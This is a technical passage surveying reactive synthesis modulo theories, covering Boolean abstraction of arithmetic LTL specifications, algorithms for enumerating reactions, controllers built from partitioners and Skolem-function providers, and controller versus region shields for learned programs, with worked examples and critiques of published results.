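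In the previous section, when the input 3 was followed by 7, a purely propositional shield output an impossible combination, with p and q both true. With the added constraint, the state is *bound* and the only legal choice for x = 7 is c₁, which makes p true and q false. Any y of at least 10 produces this combination.

The reactions also avoid the opposite error, which the 2019 feasibility check made. Applied as written, that check excluded "y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x" for all inputs. Boolean abstraction excludes it only for inputs of at most 9 and keeps it as c₄ for the others. In *bound*, the system needs c₄ to satisfy the specification when the input is at least 10.

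### Integers and reals

The second example, also under "always", is the specification from the first section that the environment wins over the integers and the system wins over the reals:

- if x < 2, then next y > 1;
- if x ≥ 2, then y < x.

It has three literals, x < 2, y > 1 and y < x, so there are again eight choices. The table numbers them in the same order as before.

| Choice | What it requires | Integer inputs that allow it | Real inputs that allow it |
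|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | x < 2 and 1 < y < x | none | 1 < x < 2 |
| c₁ | x < 2, y > 1 and y ≥ x | x ≤ 1 | x < 2 |
| c₂ | x < 2, y ≤ 1 and y < x | x ≤ 1 | x < 2 |
| c₃ | x < 2 and x ≤ y ≤ 1 | x ≤ 1 | x ≤ 1 |
| c₄ | x ≥ 2 and 1 < y < x | x ≥ 3 | x ≥ 2 |
| c₅ | x ≥ 2 and y ≥ x | x ≥ 2 | x ≥ 2 |
| c₆ | x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1 | x ≥ 2 | x ≥ 2 |
| c₇ | x ≥ 2, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x | none | none |

Over the integers, the reactions are {c₁, c₂, c₃} for x ≤ 1, {c₅, c₆} for x = 2 and {c₄, c₅, c₆} for x ≥ 3. Over the reals, they are {c₁, c₂, c₃} for x ≤ 1, {c₀, c₁, c₂} for 1 < x < 2 and {c₄, c₅, c₆} for x ≥ 2. The 2023 paper lists only two of the integer reactions, omitting the one for x ≥ 3. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) lists all three.

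The temporal part of the game is the same in both theories. After an input below 2, the system is in *bound* and must make y > 1 true. If the next input is at least 2, the system must also make y < x true, and c₄ is the only choice that does both. Over the reals, every input of at least 2 allows c₄, so the system does not lose. Over the integers, x = 2 does not allow c₄, so *bound* is a losing state. The environment can force a move from *free* to *bound* with any input below 2, so *free* is also losing and the winning region is empty.

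Omitting the integer reaction for x ≥ 3 does no harm here, because that reaction contains every choice that x = 2 allows, plus c₄. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues explain that a clever environment never plays such an input, since x = 2 gives the system strictly less freedom. Omitting x = 2 instead would make the specification appear realizable.

### Why the translation preserves realizability

Rodríguez and Sánchez prove in the 2024 journal version that the original specification and its translation are equi-realizable, meaning that either both are realizable or neither is. The proof turns a winning strategy for one game into a winning strategy for the other.

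Suppose the system has a winning strategy for the Boolean game. When the environment plays a number x in the arithmetic game, the arithmetic strategy finds the reaction r whose characteristic formula x satisfies. It passes the corresponding proposition to the Boolean strategy, which returns a choice c. The added constraint guarantees that c belongs to r, so some y satisfies f_c(x, y), and the arithmetic strategy outputs such a y. Every literal then has the same truth value as the proposition that replaced it. Since this holds at every step, the whole formula has the same truth value on both infinite traces.

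Conversely, suppose the system can win the arithmetic game. When the environment in the Boolean game picks a reaction r, the Boolean strategy selects a number x that satisfies F_r and computes the arithmetic strategy's response y. It then outputs the truth values of the literals under x and y. These values form a choice that x allows, so the choice belongs to r and satisfies the added constraint.

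The proof needs three facts about reactions. First, every input has a reaction, namely the set of all choices that the input allows. Second, no input has more than one, because any two reactions differ on at least one choice, and the formula for one requires that choice to be possible while the formula for the other requires it to be impossible. Third, no valid reaction is empty, because any number the system outputs gives the literals some truth values.

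The first half of the proof works only without the fetch operator. The new strategy may output any y that produces c, because no later literal can refer back to that y. With the fetch operator, a rule could compare the next output with the present one, so y = 10 and y = 1,000 might produce the same choice now but constrain the next output very differently.

Because the proof compares complete traces, it covers every LTL formula, including liveness properties such as "eventually". The translation also preserves the type of specification, because the added part only restricts what may happen within each step. A safety specification therefore remains a safety specification and still has a winning region. The arithmetic strategy needs no more states than the Boolean one. Since every realizable LTL specification has a finite-state strategy, so does every realizable specification in the fetch-free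 fragment, even if the variables range over all integers.

### Which theories qualify

An SMT solver tests a candidate reaction r by deciding whether ∃x F_r(x) is true. The formula is true if some input allows an output for every choice in r and no output for any choice outside r. Moving the existential quantifiers to the front gives a formula of the form ∃\*∀\*. If the theory's ∃\*∀\* fragment is decidable, every test ends with an answer. Since there are only finitely many candidates and realizability for propositional LTL is decidable, realizability in the fetch-free fragment is then decidable too.

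Linear arithmetic over the natural numbers, the integers or the rationals meets this condition. Arithmetic with multiplication over the real or complex numbers also meets it, although the complex theory has no order and so no literals such as y ≤ x. Integer arithmetic with multiplication between variables does not meet it, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. A specification may also mix literals from several suitable theories, as long as literals from different theories share no variables. The translation then handles each theory separately.

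According to Rodríguez and Sánchez, earlier methods for specifications with numbers either were not guaranteed to terminate or covered only part of LTL. A 2013 method combined an LTL synthesizer with a solver for real arithmetic but overestimated what the system could do, so its answers about realizability were not exact. Temporal stream logic, a related language whose formulas can store a computed value for later steps, is more expressive than the fetch-free fragment. Its realizability problem is undecidable even for safety specifications over linear integer arithmetic.

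### The number of candidate reactions

The basic algorithm tests every candidate reaction. A specification with n literals has 2ⁿ choices and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) candidates. Three literals give 256 candidates, four give 65,536, five give about 4.3 billion and six give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing all the candidates for six literals would take more than half a million years at a million tests per second.

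For most specifications, it is easy to reduce the number of tests. If two groups of literals share no variables, the algorithm can process each group separately, so six literals that split into two independent groups of three need 2 × 256 = 512 tests. The engineer can also combine constraints, because the method accepts any quantifier-free formula of the theory in place of a literal. For example, the bounds 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 100 can count as one literal if the specification never uses them separately.

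### Pruning the search

Within a group, Rodríguez and Sánchez reduce the number of tests by learning from each result. They use partial reactions, which they call quasi-reactions, where some choices are marked possible, some are marked impossible, and the rest are left open. If no input satisfies a partial reaction, every candidate that extends it is invalid.

In the example with the threshold 10, ten contradictory partial reactions are enough to eliminate all 253 invalid candidates:

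- No input allows c₀, and none allows c₇. This leaves 64 candidates.
- An input that allows c₁ or c₂ allows both, and an input that allows any of c₄, c₅ and c₆ allows all three. This leaves 8.
- Every input allows exactly one of c₁ and c₄. This leaves 4.
- No input allows both c₃ and c₄. This leaves the three valid reactions.

Each of the ten contradictions concerns at most two choices, so an SMT solver can prove it with a small query.

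A second reduction can drop any valid reaction that contains all the choices of another and some more, because the environment never needs the larger one. For example, once the search has found {c₁, c₂} for x = 9, it can skip {c₁, c₂, c₃} for x ≤ 8. This does not affect realizability, but it can make a shield more intrusive.

The faster algorithms manage the search with a SAT solver, a program that finds satisfying assignments for propositional formulas. The formula has one variable for each choice, so each satisfying assignment describes a candidate that the search has not yet ruled out. An SMT query tests the candidate:

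1. If the candidate is valid, the algorithm records it and adds a clause that rules out all candidates with the same choices and possibly more.
2. If the candidate is invalid, a second query tests whether the choices that it declares impossible are contradictory on their own. If so, a new clause rules out every candidate that declares at least these choices impossible. Otherwise, the clause rules out only the candidate itself.
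3. The search ends when the SAT formula has no satisfying assignment left.

For example, suppose the SAT solver returns a candidate that contains every choice except c₁ and c₄. This candidate is invalid, and the second query shows that every input allows c₁ or c₄. The new clause therefore rules out all 64 candidates that exclude both.

Another algorithm adds a second SAT search inside the first. When a candidate is invalid, the inner search drops some of the candidate's statements about choices and tests whether the rest still contradict each other. Smaller sets of contradictory statements rule out more candidates, but each test requires another SMT query. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore limit the number of inner queries, and in some settings they start the inner search only after every second, third or twentieth invalid candidate.

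All these algorithms find every minimal reaction, meaning every valid reaction that contains no smaller valid reaction. They may also keep some larger ones, depending on the order of the search. If the SAT solver returns {c₁, c₂, c₃} before {c₁, c₂}, the translation includes both.

Checking a proposed list of reactions takes far fewer queries than finding one. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe a check that uses one query per reaction to confirm that the reaction is valid, and one more to confirm that every input satisfies the formula of some reaction on the list. For the three reactions in the first example, this takes four queries instead of 256. An engineer who has changed one rule of a specification can therefore reuse the old list as a first guess.

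The journal version also gives a weaker check for pruned lists, but the printed condition is too weak because it requires only that every input allow at least one choice from some reaction on the list. In the second example over the integers, a list without the reaction for x = 2 would pass, because x = 2 allows c₅, which also belongs to the reaction for x ≥ 3. The translation would then be realizable although the original is not. The condition must instead require every input to allow *all* choices of some reaction on the list. The faulty list then fails, because x = 2 does not allow c₄.

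### Experiments

Rodríguez and Sánchez implemented the algorithms in Python and used Z3 as both the SMT and the SAT solver. They first measured how the running time grows with the number of literals. The test specification has one environment variable x and one system variable y. Its smallest version has the literals y > −2 and y < x, and each larger version adds another comparison of x with a constant.

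| Literals | Candidate reactions | Exhaustive search | One SAT search | Nested SAT searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | 0.18 s |
| 3 | 256 | 3.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,842 s | 109 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | no result | 7,151 s | 69 s |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | no result | no result | 402 s |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | no result | no result | 3,596 s |

For six literals, the nested search needed 4,792 outer and 9,941 inner queries. Pruning thus avoids almost all of the exhaustive search, but each literal beyond three still multiplies the running time by four to fourteen.

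The other tests used six specifications modelled on industrial cases. Rodríguez and Sánchez split the literals in each into groups that share no variables. For each specification, the table shows the group that took longest, the fastest algorithm's time on that group, and the time the synthesis tool Strix then needed to decide the translated specification.

| Specification | Groups | Slowest group | Time for that group | Strix |
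|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight lift | 4 | 1 variable, 7 literals | 32 s | 4.4 s |
| Autonomous train | 8 | 4 variables, 12 literals | 6,571 s | 5.1 s |
| Charging of electric vehicles | 1 | 2 variables, 2 literals | 0.09 s | 4.4 s |
| Food processor | 1 | 3 variables, 5 literals | 2.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Protection against data loss over USB | 2 | 3 variables, 5 literals | 232 s | 3.9 s |
| Aviation sensors | 2 | 3 variables, 6 literals | 195 s | 6.1 s |

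The time depends on who controls the variables as well as on the number of literals. The aviation specification also has a group with eight literals, which took only 18 seconds. The environment controls all of the group's variables, so every input leaves the system exactly one choice, and the search needed 256 queries to find the 256 valid reactions. The slowest group of the freight lift is also easy, because the system controls its only variable. The environment therefore cannot influence the literals, and there is only one valid reaction.

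Nearly all the time for the larger specifications goes into the translation. The eight groups of the train specification took about three hours in total to translate, while Strix needed about five seconds for the result. Most of those five seconds may be overhead, because Strix ran in a virtual machine and took 4.1 seconds even for the smallest test specification, which another tool, AbsSynthe, solved in 0.06 seconds outside the virtual machine. The slow part of the translation is the search through the candidates. The arithmetic does not seem to be the bottleneck, since Rodríguez and Sánchez got similar times when they ran the same test specification with three to six literals over the integers and over the reals. With six literals, the times were 679 and 723 seconds, respectively.

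The reported times favour the nested search because they come from the best settings for each group, which a user with a new specification would not know in advance. They are also averages over several runs, and for the test specification with five literals the slowest run took almost three times as long as the average. The times for the slowest train and USB groups are hard to interpret because the published details conflict. The appendix assigns all variables in these groups to the system, which would leave one valid reaction in each, but the results list 104 and 32. Either the appendix is wrong about who controls the variables or the experiments used different specifications.

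## Controllers that output numbers, 2024

An LTL tool that solves the translated specification produces a controller for propositions. In the example with the threshold 10, this controller reads *less*, *nine* or *more* and outputs truth values for *low*, p and q. But a device that receives x = 12 from a sensor has to respond with a number. In *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023), Rodríguez and Sánchez added one component before the Boolean controller and one after it to translate between numbers and propositions. They extended this design and measured its speed in *Adaptive Reactive Synthesis for LTL and LTLf Modulo Theories* (2024). The last component in their design calls an SMT solver at every step. In *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024), Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez replaced the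 solver with functions computed in advance.

### Partitioner, Boolean controller and provider

The partitioner finds the reaction that belongs to an input. The simplest version substitutes the input into each reaction's characteristic formula in turn until one is true. For arithmetic, quantifier elimination can simplify these formulas beforehand, so the partitioner in the example only checks whether x ≤ 8, x = 9 or x ≥ 10. For theories that do not allow quantifier elimination, the partitioner needs to query a solver while the system runs.

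If the search for reactions pruned its list, the partitioner needs a weaker test, which checks only the half of each formula that requires the listed choices to be possible. Suppose the list lacks {c₁, c₂, c₃}, the reaction for x ≤ 8. The input 5 then satisfies no full formula on the list, because the formula for {c₁, c₂} also requires c₃ to be impossible. But 5 allows both c₁ and c₂, so the partitioner can safely assign it to {c₁, c₂}. Both 2024 papers define the partitioner with the full formula, although their main example uses a pruned list.

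The Boolean controller comes from an ordinary synthesis tool and contains all the system's memory. It implements a single strategy rather than the whole winning region. With a different synthesis tool, the same design also works for LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces.

The provider receives the choice and the input, and returns output values that give every literal the chosen truth value. The translation guarantees that such values exist.

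Suppose the previous input was 3, so the controller is in the state *bound* and must output a value of at least 10. The next input is x = 12.

1. The partitioner finds that 12 ≥ 10 and passes *more* to the controller. This reaction contains c₄, c₅ and c₆.
2. The controller must make y ≥ 10 true because of the previous input and y ≤ x true because of the current one. Only c₄ does both, so the controller outputs c₄ and moves to *free*.
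3. The provider substitutes 12 for x in the literals of c₄, which leaves y ≥ 10 and y ≤ 12. It outputs 10, 11 or 12.

Together, the three parts carry out the strategy from the first half of the equi-realizability proof. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the combination satisfies the original specification whenever the partitioner and provider are correct. Engineers can therefore replace the provider without resynthesizing the Boolean controller.

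### A solver at every step

In the first design, the provider sends its formula, with the input values already filled in, to the SMT solver Z3, which only has to find a y that satisfies a conjunction of literals. The method works with any theory for which a solver can produce such values. If the solver might not terminate for a theory, the controller can still run, but some steps may never produce an output.

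The engineer can add preferences to the query as soft constraints, which the solver satisfies if it can and otherwise ignores. For x = 12 and c₄, preferring the smallest value gives 10 and preferring the largest gives 12. The engineer can also prefer the value closest to a reference point or, to avoid abrupt jumps, closest to the previous output. In a driving example by Rodríguez and Sánchez, one rule requires y to stay below a value x that the environment sets. This rule alone would allow a car to crawl, so they suggest the soft constraint y > x − k, where another program can supply k during operation.

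Preferences cannot cause a violation, because every candidate gives the literals the same truth values and the Boolean game continues as before. For the same reason, a preference can only select among values that fit the controller's choice. In *free*, the input 12 permits any y up to 12. If the controller always selects c₄ for this input, a preference for the smallest value gives 10, although smaller values would also be safe.

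### Functions computed in advance

A Skolem function replaces the search for a value with a formula that computes one. For a reaction r and a choice c in r, the provider needs a function h such that

∀x (F_r(x) → f_c(x, h(x)))

For *more* and c₄, the constant function h(x) = 10 is enough, because 10 ≤ 10 ≤ x whenever x ≥ 10. For c₅, which requires y > x, h(x) = x + 1 works. The provider is a collection of such functions, one for each pair of reaction and choice the controller can produce.

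Rodríguez and colleagues generate the functions with AEval, a tool for linear arithmetic that returns nested case distinctions. Their version of the example uses a threshold of 2 instead of 10. For inputs below 2 and the choice that makes y > 1 true and y ≤ x false, AEval returns a function that outputs 0 if x ≥ 2, x + 1 if 1 < x < 2, and 2 otherwise. Over the integers, this function always outputs 2, because inputs of at least 2 belong to the other reaction and no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2.

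Preferences become part of the formula from which AEval computes the function. If the engineer asks for the largest value in the pair *more* and c₄, the function becomes h(x) = x. A function may also take an extra input z, such as the previous output. Adding the constraint y > z to the literal y > x then makes the outputs increase at every step. The fetch-free fragment cannot express this requirement.

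Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues had already used Skolem functions for synthesis in *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (2016), extracting them from proofs that a safety contract is realizable. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, this line of work covers only safety properties, and its algorithms may not terminate. With Boolean abstraction, the LTL tool handles behavior over time, and each Skolem function only has to solve a single step.

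### When function synthesis fails

A constraint in a Skolem formula must be satisfiable for every input of the reaction. Over the natural numbers, no function can always satisfy both y > x and y < 100, because x may be 99 or more. A solver given y < 100 as a soft constraint would satisfy it whenever possible and ignore it otherwise. To get a Skolem function, the engineer has to weaken the constraint, for example to "if x ≤ 98, then y < 100".

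Over the reals, there may also be no permitted value closest to a given number, although there always is over the integers. For example, if the permitted values are the reals above 3, none is closest to 3, so the function can only come within a chosen tolerance ε of the greatest lower bound on the distance.

Other functions exist but need operations that the theory lacks. If a choice requires 2y ≤ x and x < 2y + 2 over the integers, the only answer is x/2 rounded down, which no finite list of cases with linear expressions can compute for all x. In *Presburger Functional Synthesis*, Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) prove that circuits that can also divide by a constant and round down can express a Skolem function for every specification in linear integer arithmetic. In nonlinear real arithmetic, the literal y² = x requires a square root, which AEval cannot produce. Rodríguez and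 Sánchez leave open whether some theories have decidable realizability but no computable provider of this kind.

Even for linear integer arithmetic, the synthesis algorithm that Akshay and colleagues give takes exponential time. They also construct specifications for which every such circuit has exponential size, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general. Synthesis takes polynomial time for specifications in a certain normal form, but converting a specification to that form can take exponential time.

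Rodríguez and colleagues did not encounter these worst cases in their experiments, where computing the functions took about two seconds. They expect Boolean abstraction to reach its limits before function synthesis does. This is plausible for their benchmarks, where no group has more than 12 literals, but a short formula can still require a large function. The restriction to linear arithmetic may loosen as the tools improve. For example, *Synthesiz3 This* (Hozzová and Bjørner, 2025) presents a solver-based method that also covers uninterpreted functions, which are function symbols with no fixed meaning.

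### Measurements

Both papers used the industrial specifications from the 2023 experiments, after Rodríguez and Sánchez had made the unrealizable ones realizable. The table shows five of the six. The synthesis time includes time spent on the translation and in the LTL tool Strix, and the provider times are averages over 10,000 steps.

| Specification | Variables, literals | Synthesis | Partitioner, per group | Boolean controller | Solver | Skolem functions |
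|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous train | 19, 36 | 9,219 s | 10–30 ms | 3.4 µs | 262 µs | 5.0 µs |
| Charging of electric vehicles | 2, 2 | 4.4 s | 10 ms | 1.2 µs | 104 µs | 1.9 µs |
| Food processor | 3, 5 | 6.2 s | 10 ms | 1.2 µs | 168 µs | 2.8 µs |
| Protection against data loss over USB | 5, 8 | 346 s | 10 ms | 1.8 µs | 304 µs | 4.8 µs |
| Aviation sensors | 11, 14 | 185 s | 20 ms | 2.9 µs | 291 µs | 5.2 µs |

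The Skolem functions were 52 to 63 times as fast as the solver. Part of this gap may come from the implementation, because the functions ran as compiled C++ while a Python program called the solver. Adding preferences changed the times little. With them, solver calls took 102 to 358 microseconds, and Skolem functions took at most 6 microseconds.

But the partitioner takes far longer than either provider. In a separate test on the small example with the threshold 2, it took 28 milliseconds per step, compared with 169 microseconds for the solver and 2.9 microseconds for the Skolem functions. Replacing the solver shortened the whole step by only 0.6 percent. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the partitioner takes most of the time and say it would be easy to optimize. If its time became negligible, a step with the Skolem functions would be about 30 times as fast as one with the solver.

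Some of the figures in the solver paper conflict. Rodríguez and Sánchez write that no step took more than 1 millisecond, which cannot include the partitioner's time. They also report that a run of 100,000 steps took 17,079 seconds, or 171 milliseconds per step, although the average times of the three parts add up to about 30 milliseconds. In the same demonstration, they give 8 as the output for the input 2, but the specification requires y ≤ 2 for that input. This is probably an error in the text, since a correct provider cannot return 8.

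The paper also compares its solver-based provider with the real-valued shields of Wu and colleagues on the 13 specifications from 2019. The provider took 106 to 214 microseconds to find output values, while the older shields took 340 to 710. The comparison leaves out the partitioner, and the two programs do different jobs, since the shields correct another system's outputs while the controller produces its own.

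To test predictability, Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the inputs 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 a hundred times. For four of the five inputs, several outputs satisfy the choice. The solver returned 2 in 380 of these 400 cases and a different value in the other 20, while the Skolem functions always returned 2. On the industrial specifications, between 2 and 9 percent of the solver's outputs deviated from the expected pattern, rising to as much as 15 percent with preferences. The earlier paper had reported differences in fewer than 1 percent of cases, possibly because it compared simulations with each other instead of with a fixed pattern.

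### Controllers with a deadline

Neither prototype is fast enough for a controller that must respond within 10 milliseconds, because the partitioner alone takes at least that long on a laptop. An engineer would have to replace the search through formulas with precomputed comparisons before the choice of provider would matter.

A device that uses a solver needs enough memory and computing power to run it, and the measured averages do not show how long the slowest call could take. Rodríguez and Sánchez looked for unusually slow calls and found none. They argue that ten literals are a very small problem for a modern solver. This makes a missed deadline unlikely for specifications like theirs, but a safety-critical device usually needs a guaranteed limit on response time. With a strict time limit, the solver may have to stop before it finds the preferred value.

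A provider made of Skolem functions contains only comparisons and arithmetic, so an engineer can use its longest branch to bound its running time. It also returns the same outputs in operation as in testing. To get both advantages, the engineer must compute all the functions before deployment. In the experiments, the program computed each function when its pair of reaction and choice first occurred, which would cause a long delay in a running device. Computing them all in advance takes more work, but the number of pairs is finite. The solver is more flexible if the theory is nonlinear or the preferences change in ways the engineer cannot foresee.

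### Proposals from a learned program

A neural network can supply the reference point for a "closest value" preference. The provider then returns the network's number if it satisfies the current choice, and otherwise the nearest number that does. Rodríguez and colleagues call this neurosymbolic reactive synthesis and note that it resembles shielding.

The combination can still override safe proposals, because the Boolean controller makes its choice without using the network's number. Suppose the controller is in *free*, the input is 12 and the network proposes 3. This is safe, since 3 ≤ 12 and no obligation carries over from the previous step. But if the controller selects c₄, the provider must output at least 10, so it replaces 3 with 10. To accept the 3, the system would have to check the proposal against every choice in the winning region.

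## Two constructions of a shield modulo theories, 2024 to 2025

Rodríguez and colleagues released their shield paper in 2024 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in April 2025. They describe two ways to combine a learned program with a Boolean abstraction. A *controller shield* keeps the Boolean controller's single strategy and lets the program choose numbers within it, so it would still replace the 3 in the last example. A *region shield* checks each proposal against the whole winning region and would accept the 3.

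### A shield from a single controller

To build a controller shield, the engineer first combines a partitioner, a Boolean controller and a provider into a complete controller. At each step, the shield receives the input x and the network's proposed output y.

1. The partitioner finds the reaction that belongs to x.
2. The Boolean controller reads the reaction, outputs a choice c and moves to its next state.
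3. The shield evaluates the literals at x and y. If every literal has the truth value that c assigns to it, the shield outputs y.
4. Otherwise the provider computes a value y′ that gives the literals these truth values, and the shield outputs y′.

Once both numbers are known, the check in step 3 only evaluates comparisons such as 11 ≥ 10, so it needs no solver. The shield calls the provider only when it replaces a proposal.

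For the specification with the threshold 10 in the state *bound*, the input 12 leaves only c₄, so the shield accepts the proposals 10, 11 and 12 and replaces all others.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a controller shield combined with any external program satisfies the specification. Step 4 always succeeds, as it does in the controller itself. Whether the shield keeps the proposal or replaces it, the literals have the truth values that the Boolean controller chose, so the numbers satisfy the original specification. The proof makes no assumption about the network, because the network does not affect these truth values.

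The proof doesn't require the specification to be a safety property, so a controller shield can also enforce liveness. If the specification is "eventually y ≥ 10", the Boolean controller makes the literal y ≥ 10 true at some step, and the shield replaces any smaller value proposed at that step. The construction works for every theory that meets the ∃\*∀\* condition. Besides arithmetic, Rodríguez and colleagues name the array property fragment, a restricted language for statements about the entries of an array.

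Their overview describes the check as testing whether x and y violate the specification. Their detailed definition is stricter, because it compares the proposal with the controller's choice, and the proof needs this stricter version. Suppose the controller for the robot that must never turn left twice in a row is set to alternate turns, starting with a right. If the network proposes a left turn at the first step, this breaks no rule. But if the shield accepted it and the controller continued its sequence unchanged, the controller would output a left turn at the second step, which would be the second in a row.

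### Why a controller shield needs numbers

In propositional LTL, a controller shield would be useless. The Boolean controller assigns a value to every output, so the shield would replace every proposal that differed from the controller's values. The combined system would behave exactly like the controller without the network.

With a theory, a choice fixes only the truth values of the literals, and many numbers can produce the same truth values. For c₄ and the input 1,000, the network can still choose among 991 values. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore consider the controller shield reasonable for LTL modulo theories, although only the region shield makes sense for propositional LTL.

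The choice and the input determine how much freedom the network keeps. For c₄ and the input 10, only one value is left. If the specification also contains true-or-false outputs, such as whether a gripper is open, the controller sets all of them. A controller shield is therefore most useful when the network mainly selects quantities, such as a speed within a permitted range.

Its main advantage is that it can use any LTL synthesis method, such as bounded synthesis, which searches for a strategy with a limited number of states and raises the limit if it finds none. Bounded synthesis does not require the full winning region, which Rodríguez and colleagues describe as slower to compute and harder to interpret than a single controller.

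### A shield from the winning region

A region shield uses the same translation, but a tool such as AbsSynthe computes the winning region of the translated specification instead of a single strategy. The shield then tracks its current state in that region.

1. The partitioner finds the reaction that belongs to the input x.
2. The shield evaluates all literals at x and the proposal y. Their truth values form exactly one choice c.
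3. If the winning region allows c for this state and reaction, the shield outputs y.
4. Otherwise the shield selects a choice that the region does allow, and the provider computes a value y′ for it.
5. The shield moves to the next state that belongs to the choice it has carried out.

The same choice can lead to more than one state in the region. The shield then stores all of them and accepts a proposal if at least one of them allows it. In the example, the input alone determines the next state, so the shield stores only one state at a time.

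Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a region shield also guarantees the specification for any external program if the specification is a safety property. Every state in the region has at least one legal choice for every reaction, and every legal choice leads to a state in the region. The shield can therefore always continue, and the truth values of the literals follow a path that stays in the region. For a safety property, every such path satisfies the translated specification, so the numbers satisfy the original specification.

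This argument fails for liveness. If the requirement is "eventually y ≥ 10", the shield could accept a smaller output at every step, so the system would never satisfy it.

The construction also works with part of the winning region, provided that every state in that part has, for every input, a legal move that stays within the part. An engineer who cannot compute the whole region could combine several controllers into such a part, which would give the network more freedom than any single controller would.

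*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that, for safety games without numbers, a shield of this kind interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action leaves the winning region, whichever winning strategy supplies the replacements. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) states the general condition, which is that there must be a maximally permissive winning strategy, one that allows everything any winning strategy allows. Safety games have such a strategy, but the requirement "eventually y ≥ 10" has none, because the system may delay for any finite number of steps, though not forever.

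### One run through both shields

Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate shielding with the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, for which the external program proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The region shield from the example handles them as follows.

| Step | Input | Proposal | State | Choice the proposal produces | Legal choices | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | *free* | c₆ | c₄, c₆ | 6 |
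| 2 | 15 | 5 | *free* | c₆ | c₄, c₆ | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | *free* | c₁ | c₁, c₂, c₃ | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | *bound* | c₁ | c₁ | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | *bound* | c₅ | c₄ | 10 |

At the last step, the previous input was 5, so y must be at least 10. The current input is 10, so y must also be at most 10. The shield replaces the proposed 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules, and leaves the other four proposals unchanged.

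A controller shield may replace more proposals, depending on which strategy the synthesis tool returns. The simplest strategy makes y ≥ 10 true at every step, which requires no memory. With this strategy, the shield also replaces the first two proposals, because 6 and 5 are below 10. Another strategy keeps y below 10 and at most x whenever nothing from the previous step forbids it. With that one, the shield accepts 6 and 5 but replaces the 13 at the third step, where the strategy requires y ≤ 7. These extra replacements are unnecessary. The tool's choice of strategy does not depend on what the network tends to propose, so the tool may not return the one that suits the network best.

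### What "less intrusive" means

Rodríguez and colleagues express the difference between the shields as a lemma. If a region shield checks the outputs of a controller shield, it never changes them, because the winning region contains every winning strategy, including the controller's. The lemma requires both shields to come from the same translated specification.

The lemma concerns what each shield permits, not how often it intervenes during a run. Under a different specification, an output above 5 must be followed by two outputs of at most 0. If the network proposes 6, 3 and 3, a region shield accepts the 6, because the system can still follow the rule, but then has to replace both 3s. A controller shield whose strategy always keeps the output between 1 and 5 replaces the 6 with 5 and accepts both 3s.

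The controller shield thus intervenes once and the region shield twice. The region shield is still minimally interfering in the usual sense, but this criterion applies to each proposal separately and does not minimize the total number of corrections. An engineer who wants few corrections over a whole run has to measure them or penalize them in the game.

### Reactions that the translation leaves out

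A region shield can also intervene more than necessary if the search for reactions skipped some. Rodríguez and colleagues call a list of reactions feasible if it contains all the minimal reactions and only valid ones. They prove that the translation from any feasible list is realizable exactly when the original specification is, because the environment never needs a reaction that leaves the system more options than a listed one does.

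There is a short test for whether a list of valid reactions is feasible:

∀x ⋁_{r ∈ R} ⋀_{c ∈ r} ∃y f_c(x, y)

R is the list, and the formula requires every input to allow all the choices of at least one reaction in R. This is the correct form of a check that appears in weaker form in the journal paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez. If R passes the check, it contains every minimal reaction r. An input that belongs to r must allow all the choices of some reaction in R, so that reaction is contained in r. Since r is minimal, the two are equal, and r is in R.

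In the example, {c₁, c₂} for x = 9 is a proper subset of {c₁, c₂, c₃} for x ≤ 8, so the minimal reactions are {c₁, c₂} and {c₄, c₅, c₆}. If the translation uses only these two, the partitioner assigns all inputs up to 9 to {c₁, c₂}, and the shield treats c₃ as illegal.

Suppose the state is *free*, the input is 0 and the network proposes 5. No rule restricts the output at this step, so 5 is harmless. It produces c₃, because 5 is above 0 and below 10. A region shield with the full list accepts 5, but one with the minimal list replaces it. The following table shows which outputs each shield permits for this state and input.

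| Shield | Permitted outputs | The proposal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning region, all reactions | every integer | accepted |
| Winning region, minimal reactions | y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 10 | replaced |
| Controller that selects c₁ | y ≥ 10 | replaced |
| Controller that selects c₂ | y ≤ 0 | replaced |
| Controller that selects c₃, all reactions | 1 ≤ y ≤ 9 | accepted |

The gap grows as the input x decreases. The minimal list excludes nine harmless values for x = 0 and 1,009 for x = −1,000. But on the five-step run, both region shields behave identically, because none of the proposals produces c₃. The effect of pruning therefore depends on where the network's proposals usually lie.

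### Choosing between permissive and intrusive shields

The most permissive shield uses the winning region and the full list of reactions. Rodríguez and colleagues say that engineers usually do not compute it because it takes too long. Of the algorithms from 2023, only the exhaustive search guarantees the full list, and it gave no result for five literals. The faster algorithms would also find the full list if they ruled out only each reaction they found, and not the larger ones that contain it, but they would need more queries.

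At the other extreme, Rodríguez and colleagues combine the minimal list with a single controller and call the resulting shield maximally intrusive. They prove that an algorithm can always compute this shield. There are finitely many reactions, so the algorithm can compare them in pairs and remove the larger one whenever one contains the other. Synthesizing a Boolean controller is also decidable.

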